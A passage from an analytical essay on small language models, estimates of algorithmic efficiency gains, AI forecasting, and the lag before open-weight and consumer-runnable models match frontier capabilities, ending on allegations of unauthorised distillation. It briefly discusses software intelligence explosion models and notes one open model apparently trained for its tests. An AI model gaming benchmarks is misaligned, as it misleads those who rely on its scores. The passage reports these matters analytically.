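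The capacity argument sets a minimum size, but today's small models may be well above the minimum for the facts they recall. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store all of it. The estimate is rough, and a model also needs parameters for language and skills. Still, 7-billion-parameter models fail many trivia questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the only reason.

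Models of equal size also differ too much for size to be the whole explanation. The table shows some results from Collado-Montañez and colleagues, who measured recall with TriviaQA and with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The last column averages five tests that mostly require understanding a passage supplied with the question.

| Model | Parameters | Recall | Using supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
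| SmolLM2-135M | 0.135 billion | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.3 billion | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.8 billion | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32.2 billion | 0.58 | 0.73 |

OLMo 2 7B recalls almost as much factual knowledge as Qwen2.5-32B, which has more than four times as many parameters, and OLMo 2 13B recalls more than Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba presumably trained Qwen2.5 on text that helped more with other abilities.

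Recall depends partly on how often the training text contains a particular fact. Li found that for well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Text that mentions a famous bridge nearly always names it but seldom gives the year it opened. Models also recalled the founding years of academic journals better than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns worse.

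The amount of junk text surrounding the facts also affects how much a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. When the useful text began with a special marker, much as a web address might identify a good source, they stored half as much. The junk was artificial, so these numbers may not apply to web text, but the experiment shows how a model can fall far short of its capacity.

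A developer could in principle fill a small model with rare facts by repeating them in different words. At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model has room for about 670 million founding years. Repeating each one 1,000 times, at 15 tokens per repetition, would take 10 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of Qwen3's training text. A 300-billion-parameter model would need 1,000 trillion tokens, far more than anyone trains on, so large models can't be full of facts repeated this often either.

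Large models' advantage in recall may come partly from learning facts after fewer repetitions, as well as from having more room to store them. Li cites a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues in which 7-billion-parameter models acquired facts much more effectively than 1-billion-parameter ones. Either cause would produce the observed link between size and recall, but repeating facts more often in the training data could make up for slow learning, not for a lack of room. The flat trend since 2023 shows that developers haven't achieved this on a large scale. They may have had little reason to try, since few customers need a small model that recalls obscure facts.

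### Search as a substitute for memory

A model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have stored it. The results for supplied text suggest that small models could benefit greatly from this. Gemma 2 2B recalls far less than OLMo 2 32B (0.35 against 0.58) but does just as well when it is given the text (0.74 against 0.73). Collado-Montañez and colleagues therefore propose building compact models that handle language well and get facts from outside sources. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that the models had failed to recall.

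These results don't show how much of the gap a small model would close with a search tool. Collado-Montañez and colleagues supplied the text themselves, and some of their tests, such as predicting the last word of a story, have little to do with looking up facts. A model using a search tool also has to write a good query, choose among pages that may contradict each other, and detect when none of them has the answer.

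A small model also has to recognize when it needs to search. On questions beyond their knowledge, Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time and declined the rest, according to Li. The smallest versions of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer only 3% to 4% of the time. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but they are the cheapest GPT-5 models, so caution seems to depend more on training than on size. A small model that can tell when to decline could presumably learn to search instead.

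Searching takes extra computation. A 3-billion-parameter model that reads 5,000 tokens of search results does about 3 × 10¹³ operations, as many as a dense 300-billion-parameter model does to write 50 tokens without searching. The small model still needs less memory, though. The 4.5 billion words of English Wikipedia take up roughly 27 GB as plain text, which a laptop can store on disk, while the large model's parameters need 600 GB of fast memory at 16 bits.

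Search works best when the question makes clear what to look up. It helps less when a problem depends on a fact the question does not mention, such as a little-known theorem or a rare side effect of a drug. A model that has never learned of the side effect may not search for it, while a larger model that has learned of it could connect it to the problem unprompted.

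## What the gains imply for forecasts of AI progress

If developers can now fit an older model's abilities into a tenth of the parameters, they could presumably use the same methods on a model of the old size and get something much more capable. That thought leads to an optimistic forecast for the largest models:

1. The size a model needs for a fixed score keeps halving every few months.
2. The improvements behind this trend work just as well in the largest models.
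3. Developers keep making the largest models bigger.
4. Frontier capability therefore grows by the product of the two trends.

At the densing law's rate, density grows about 11-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that notable models' training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates would give a 44-fold gain each year. Each of the first three steps is partly true, but the product counts some gains twice and includes others that can't help the largest models.

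### Counting the same compute twice

Forecasters usually work with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen starting date. If better methods since that date let a developer reach a given level of capability with a tenth of the compute, the developer's effective compute is ten times its actual training compute.

Capability density measures capability per parameter, not per unit of training compute. From LLaMA-65B to Qwen3-1.7B, the parameter count fell 38-fold but training compute fell only 1.5-fold, because the smaller model trained on far more text. A forecast that multiplies the 38-fold reduction by the growth in training compute counts the extra training twice.

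The 1.5-fold difference in training compute is too low to use in a forecast, because such a small model uses training compute inefficiently. The Chinchilla formula suggests that Alibaba's recipe could have reached the same score in a larger model with 1/9 to 1/34 of the compute. It would then have needed 13 to 50 times less compute than Meta's, which over 26 months is a gain of 3.3-fold to 6.1-fold a year. Some of that gain probably comes from training aimed at the test, but it is a much more sensible figure for a forecast than 11-fold.

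### Which improvements help the largest models

Distillation mostly doesn't help developers surpass the most capable existing models. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer may be able to match that model with 10²⁴ FLOP by using it as a teacher. But a student trained with the full 10²⁵ FLOP has no better teacher to learn from, as Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. There may be exceptions, since Ho thinks OpenAI could have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training. Pruning and quantization don't help either, except by making a large model cheaper to run.

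Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by pairing model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), well short of the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

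These runs were tiny, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text and need so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times. If so, some of the gains from better data apply mainly to small models.

Reasoning training has clearly improved frontier models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. So the second step holds for reasoning training, one of the most important causes, but fails for distillation and is uncertain for data.

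The third step depends on money and chips. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* estimated that AI chips took up about 15% of the world's relevant chip-making capacity, so their share can double fewer than three times before they take up all of it. It projected that compute growth would slow by around 2029, and AI progress perhaps two or three years later.

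### Catching up and moving the frontier

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute.

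Whenever a small model matches a larger predecessor, it is catching up to a level of capability that has already been reached. Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier, because developers can train on existing models' outputs and know that the goal is achievable. The first model to reach a level may also have used far more compute than necessary.

Catch-up is also easier to measure than frontier progress. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well an old method would have performed with a modern budget. Nobody ran that experiment at the time, so researchers have to infer the answer from a formula.

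*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did this with the Chinchilla formula, replacing a model's actual parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow each year:

N_eff = N × exp(a × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b × (Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year, Y₀ is the reference year, and a and b are growth rates fitted to the data. For 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly threefold a year. The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any moment. Ho, one of the researchers, now says that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

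The newer estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses test scores instead of loss. They fitted one ability value, C, to each of 179 models and one difficulty value to each of 38 benchmarks, so that models could be compared even if they had taken different tests. They then assumed

C = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama generations, each of which used one recipe throughout. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

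That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations give 5-fold and 4-fold, Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues left out models known to be distilled, which makes their result more relevant to the frontier and less so to small models. The rate rose to 9-fold when they looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

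For each of 13 score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach that level, then fits a line to the trend. This method needs no formula for ability. From 2023 to 2025, the median rate of decline in the compute needed is 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels is about 60-fold.

The estimated rate of progress varies widely with the score. It is twofold a year at 50 and 30,000-fold at 45. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that Grok 3 was the first model in its data to reach 45, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less estimated compute. Methods did not improve tenfold in that week, so the rate at 45 is not a reliable measure of progress. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average falls to 44-fold and the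 median stays at 16. The method also ignores the compute used for teacher models and longer answers, and newer models have been trained more for the tests. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check on later models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, both score 145.0. DeepSeek's model took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If Alibaba trained its model on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the 3 billion active parameters imply about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute therefore fell about sixfold in six and a half months, or roughly 26-fold a year. The token count is a guess and this is only one pair of models, but the result is within MIRI's range and far above threefold.

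| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a fixed performance | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | To 2025 | Training compute for a fixed ability, frontier models, known distilled models excluded | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least training compute for a score already reached | 16-fold to 60-fold |
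| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Gains rebuilt from experiments, at the growing compute of notable models | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Data and recipe, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6-fold |

The estimates don't really contradict each other, because they measure different things. A forecast of when a small developer will match today's best model should start from MIRI's figure. For forecasts of the best models, a figure between 3-fold and 10-fold seems reasonable. Ho guesses about 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, when post-training is included.

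### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the progress measured in earlier studies. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than twofold. All the improvements they tested together reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. That is far less than the 22,000-fold reduction estimated for 2012 to 2023.

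Scale explains much of the difference. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as both were trained with more compute. If the trend continues to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable 2023 model, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for an estimated 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and text accounts for 3.7-fold. Everything else contributes 2.6-fold, and together these factors multiply to about 3,360-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be only 20-fold.

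On this account, most of the measured progress came from applying more compute to a few old inventions. If compute stopped growing, much of the progress would stop too, even if researchers kept working at the same pace.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of dense transformers, with no growth. A forecaster who applies a historical rate measured against LSTMs to today's transformers may be projecting gains that developers have already made.

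However, Gundlach and colleagues experimented with models of at most 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated over several orders of magnitude to get their result for 2023. They also didn't test data, post-training or reasoning, which account for much of the recent improvement in small models. They use "small scale" to mean little training compute, not few parameters. Qwen3-1.7B used about 28 times as much compute as their 2023 reference point, so a modern small model can benefit fully from inventions that need large-scale training.

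### Whether small models show that scaling is ending

Some people instead conclude that if small models keep beating much larger ones, building the largest possible model looks like a poor bet. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in the 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing fast.

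Many small language models match larger predecessors. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3 8B scores 116.3, while Falcon-180B, released seven months earlier, scores 111.7. Such pairs are evidence that methods have improved, but they don't show that size has stopped mattering.

Among models trained with the same recipe, larger ones still perform better. Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. The gain per doubling of size falls from about 3.2 points between the first two models to 1.4 between the last two, which lends Hooker's case some support. However, the 8-billion model's score has a large uncertainty, and a smaller gain may still be worth a lot to a company competing for the lead.

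Easy tests can also make size look less valuable than it is. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − difficulty))),

where s is the steepness of the curve. On their scale, GPT-4.5 has an ability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Take s = 5 as an example. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5, the two models score 95% and nearly 100%, which looks like a tie. On one with a difficulty of 2.5, they score 11% and 68%. A small model can draw level with a large one on the first kind of test and still be far behind on the second.

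GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the view that progress depends on scale. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, yet GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the index and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. At the recent pace of frontier progress, a gain of that size would take more than ten months.

Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 had reasoning training. Ho cites an estimate that this kind of training improved early reasoning models as much on some tests as ten times the pretraining compute would have. When a developer finds a new use for compute that yields much larger gains than the old one, it makes sense to put the next budget there, even if the old one still works.

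Reasoning training also needs compute, so OpenAI changed what it scaled. The amount of compute this training needs can't stay small for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rapid scaling of reinforcement learning for only another year or two before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. After that, reasoning training can grow only as fast as the total supply of compute.

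GPT-5 also shows that comparing a single pair of models can badly mislead a forecaster. It came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Ho gives this figure as an example of an estimate nobody should believe.

### Price per token and cost per task

Falling prices are another popular measure of progress, partly because companies publish them. According to Epoch AI, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Using later data, MIRI calculated a median decline of 37-fold a year.

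But customers pay for finished work, and newer models often generate many more tokens to complete it, so *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of reaching a given benchmark result. That cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year, though the drop was almost 32-fold for the more capable models and only 1.7-fold for the weakest. For open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the study attributes about a threefold drop a year to better algorithms.

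More recent data may be too poor to show whether prices are rising or falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplies each model's price by the tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. Its central estimate is that the price per completed task, adjusted for quality, has risen since April 2025, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include a steep fall. The main problem is that the token counts date from July and August 2026, and for two-thirds of the observations the study had to apply them to earlier months.

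A cheaper model may also be less capable. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, which came out eleven weeks earlier at five times the token price. In OpenAI's figures, Luna does better on 9 of 23 benchmarks and worse on the other 14. On a test of recall from long texts, it scores 41%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. Luna is still good value for many jobs.

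Cost per completed task is the right measure for forecasting how much work AI will do in the economy, and price per token can be badly misleading. Neither measure helps much in predicting when the frontier will reach a new level, because prices also depend on chips, competition and profit margins. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) treats the threefold figure from prices as agreeing with the threefold figure for training compute. But the first concerns the cost of running models and the second the cost of training them, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

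### What the rate does to a projection

Many forecasting models estimate the training compute that a future ability would need with today's methods, then project when effective compute will reach that amount. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, uses an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), taken from research on image recognition. The 80% range is 1.8-fold to 6-fold a year, or 3-fold to 35-fold over two years. Another setting adjusts for the possibility that progress towards more general AI is faster or slower.

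The assumed rate of efficiency gains can move the predicted date by years. Suppose an ability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, effective compute grows 11.6-fold a year and reaches the required level in 3.8 years. If it halves every 3.5 months, effective compute reaches that level in 2.4 years. Ho notes that Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, which originally gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI, may have been more than a decade too late because it underestimated this kind of progress.

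Over two years, the two rates give very different multipliers but more similar capabilities, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. This table uses Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168 and the same growth in training compute. The last column compares each gain with the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is 0.56 on their scale.

| Compute needed for a fixed result | Efficiency gain in two years | Growth in effective compute | Gain in ability | In steps from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 |
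|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't change | none | 17-fold | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| Halves every 8 months | 8-fold | 134-fold | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| Halves every 3.5 months | 116-fold | 1,950-fold | 1.27 | 2.3 |

The optimistic argument mistakenly relies here on the densing law's figure of 3.5 months, which describes parameters. This mistake multiplies the efficiency gain by 14.5 and raises the projected gain in ability by just over half.

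Errors in the estimated rate of efficiency gains matter more in models of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve the methods used to build their successors. In these models, each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, and progress speeds up if r is above 1. Researchers estimate r by comparing past efficiency gains with the growth in research effort, so changing the estimated gain from threefold to tenfold a year roughly doubles the estimate of r. Many estimates of r are already close to 1.

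But if most past gains came from scaling up a few inventions, crediting them all to research overestimates r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers could then invent much better algorithms and see little benefit until someone built more data centres. The paper treats the older models as conclusively refuted, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from such small networks. Ho thinks an explosion now looks less likely than before, but that the need for compute may not prevent one.

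A forecaster interested only in the frontier can avoid much of this by extending the frontier's own trend, which already includes every improvement that worked in the largest models. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had risen by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on Epoch AI's index. A forecast made this way in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have been slightly too low. The method has done well since then. In the ten months after GPT-5, the best score rose from 150.0 to Claude Fable 5's 162.5, or about 15 points a year.

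## How fast capabilities spread

On most tests, the first open-weight model of any size to match a new frontier result appears about three to seven months later, and the first matching model that fits on one consumer graphics card appears roughly six to twelve months after the result. There is no standard measure of how long a capability takes to reach wide use, but this can happen before either model appears, because people can pay to use a closed model as soon as it goes on sale.

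### Until an open-weight model catches up

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

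That rule is generous, since it can count an open model as level when it is probably still behind. If the open model has to score higher than the older one, the average delay rises to six months. The gap in scores also suggests the longer figure, since the best open model was 8 points behind the frontier on average, or about seven months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

Open models' lag behind closed ones doesn't seem to be shrinking. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months and 7 points. Both estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes don't release their most capable models.

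Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method and a different index, Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. He counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The delay was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

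Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days, so these figures show no clear trend either. Raschka's method ignores uncertainty in the scores, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a doubtful case because it did much worse on familiar programming tasks after researchers altered them slightly. If training for the tests also raised its index score, the real delay is longer than 93 days.

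All these methods identify the older closed model that today's best open model matches, but they can't predict when an open model will match today's best closed one. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Delays in cyber capabilities

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by themselves. One of these attacks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

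The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The seven-month figure comes from the simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because there are only a few. A model may also fail on them because it can't keep to a long plan, even if it has the necessary cyber skills. The networks have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected company.

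Other people tested GLM-5.2 more broadly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it matched GPT-5.4, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?* Depending on the test, the same model was therefore anywhere from about three to seven months behind:

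| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model at about the same level | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, per yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capabilities, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated networks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps in cyber capability it had seen in two closed models in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The next leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, fell short of the best closed models in a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench,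 a test built on real flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the American models 76%.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a delay of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on a new cyber index. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the delay has grown. Epoch AI also found a delay of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

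The delay before people can download a capability depends on developers' release decisions as well as on technical progress. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work.

### Until one consumer graphics card can run it

The main estimate of this delay for consumer hardware comes from Epoch AI, which found in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single gaming card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Epoch fitted one straight line to the record scores of these models and another to those of frontier models, then measured the average distance between the lines in months. The delay was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LMArena.

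These estimates depend on which models fit on a graphics card. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit storage at 0.54 bytes per parameter, 2 GiB for the software and 6.6 GiB for intermediate results when the text is 8,000 tokens long. Under these assumptions, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, with 29.8 GiB of usable memory, can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

For a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens, the intermediate results would take about 15 GiB, leaving 12.8 GiB, enough for only about 25 billion parameters. Software can reduce this, but a model that fits on the card for short answers may not fit for long ones. The published scores can also overstate how well a compressed model performs, since Artificial Analysis tests models at full precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that 4-bit versions of dense models score one to three index points lower.

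Epoch AI's list of its work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware, but Epoch's Capabilities Index allows a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter open model, came out on 25 February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind. The margins of error overlap, and the more generous 5% rule would probably give a shorter delay.

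Raschka's dates give another rough check. The best models with up to 40 billion parameters, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B, scored 306 and 303 on the Progress Index in November. Claude Fable 5 had passed both scores on 9 June, and another closed model may have done so earlier. By 3 December, these small models were therefore at least 177 days behind. Both checks agree with the 2025 range, but neither is precise enough to show whether the delay has changed.

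People whose computers have more memory get a capability sooner, though perhaps not by much. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that in May 2026, the best open model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory scored 47 on the Intelligence Index. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and took up 15 GB at 4 bits. Two years earlier, the best model for such a laptop had scored 10. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on this index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10. The rise from 10 to 47 does show how much users can gain from better models without buying more memory.

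### Until many people use it

Widespread use is the hardest to put a date on, because matching another model on benchmarks doesn't make people switch. DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. In their view, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were the models that could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had already made Anthropic a lot of money. They were writing in August 2026, about a year and a half after R1 came out.

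The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, and it rests on the writers' judgement rather than a count of users. But it is consistent with what small models do well, since many match older models first on mathematics and short programming problems, while much paid work consists of long tasks.

As Anthropic's sales also illustrate, most people get a new capability by paying for a closed model that runs in a data centre, rather than by downloading one. An open model arrives later as a cheaper or more private substitute. For these users, price probably matters more than whether a model fits on their graphics card.

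The savings can be large. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another such comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, and the cheaper models are good at these tasks. The comparisons are not enough to predict how many people will switch.

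### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why capabilities can spread quickly without the leaders losing their lead. Better chips and training methods let more developers afford to train a model with a given capability (the *access effect*), and they also let every developer train a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*). Because the best-funded developers benefit too, they will usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

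A simple calculation shows how both effects work together. If a follower has 1/r of the leader's training compute and better methods multiply the value of that compute by g each year, the follower will match the leader's present model after

ln r / ln g years.

With r = 10 and g = 6 (the previous section's central estimate for frontier models), that takes about 15 months. If the follower's compute also grows 4.1-fold a year, g becomes 24.6 and the wait falls to about 9 months. By then the leader has used the same improvements to build a better model, so if both continue at the same rates, the follower stays about 9 months behind.

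The measured delays support the main prediction. Closed models have reached new levels first on every index above, and the average delay before open-weight models match them has stayed at a few months since 2023. Small models and the leading models have both become far better over that time.

However, followers catch up faster than the calculation predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much. At a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, closing that gap should take 16 months. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Even with a 60-fold gain each year, the highest of MIRI's averages for catching up, closing the gap would take seven months.

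The comparison is rough, because Kimi scored slightly lower and Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Still, the calculation leaves out a follower's advantages, such as training on the leader's outputs.

The access effect concerns who can afford to train a model, but open weights also spread capabilities to people who pay nothing for training. One well-funded developer that releases its weights can give a capability to everyone whose hardware can run the model. As small models improve, more people have hardware that can run a model with that capability.

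The leaders' head start gives everyone else some time to prepare. AISI makes this point about cyber defence, where organisations can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an open model of equal ability. On its figures, they have four to seven months, which is a short time for a large organisation to replace old software. Developers can't extend that time once an equally capable open model is out, because they can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

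### Whether knowledge spreads more slowly

If factual recall takes more parameters than reasoning does, recall should reach consumer graphics cards later. Epoch AI's delays are almost the same for GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but this is a weak test because both exams mix knowledge with reasoning.

On tests that isolate recall, small models seem to take much longer to catch up. Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 (medium setting) on the Intelligence Index within about half a year of GPT-5's release, but it was still far behind on the factual questions in AA-Omniscience.

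Bojie Li's data on obscure facts give a rough estimate of how long such a gap might last. At the slow rate of improvement he found, small models would need almost ten years to recall as much as models ten times their size do today. At the top of his confidence interval for that rate, they would need almost four years. Small models have closed a similar gap in mathematical ability in a year or two.

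This extrapolation assumes that developers will continue to give little attention to obscure facts. It also applies only to models that have to be small. An open model with a trillion parameters has plenty of room for facts, so open-weight models needn't take longer to catch up on knowledge than on reasoning. People who run a small model at home will have to wait longer for the same knowledge, or let the model search for it.

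### Distilling closed models without permission

Leading AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese developers of distilling models they didn't own. If the accusations are right, open-weight models follow the leading models so quickly partly because their developers copy them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the most detailed allegations. On 23 February, the company accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to improve their own models:

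| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Abilities Anthropic says they targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

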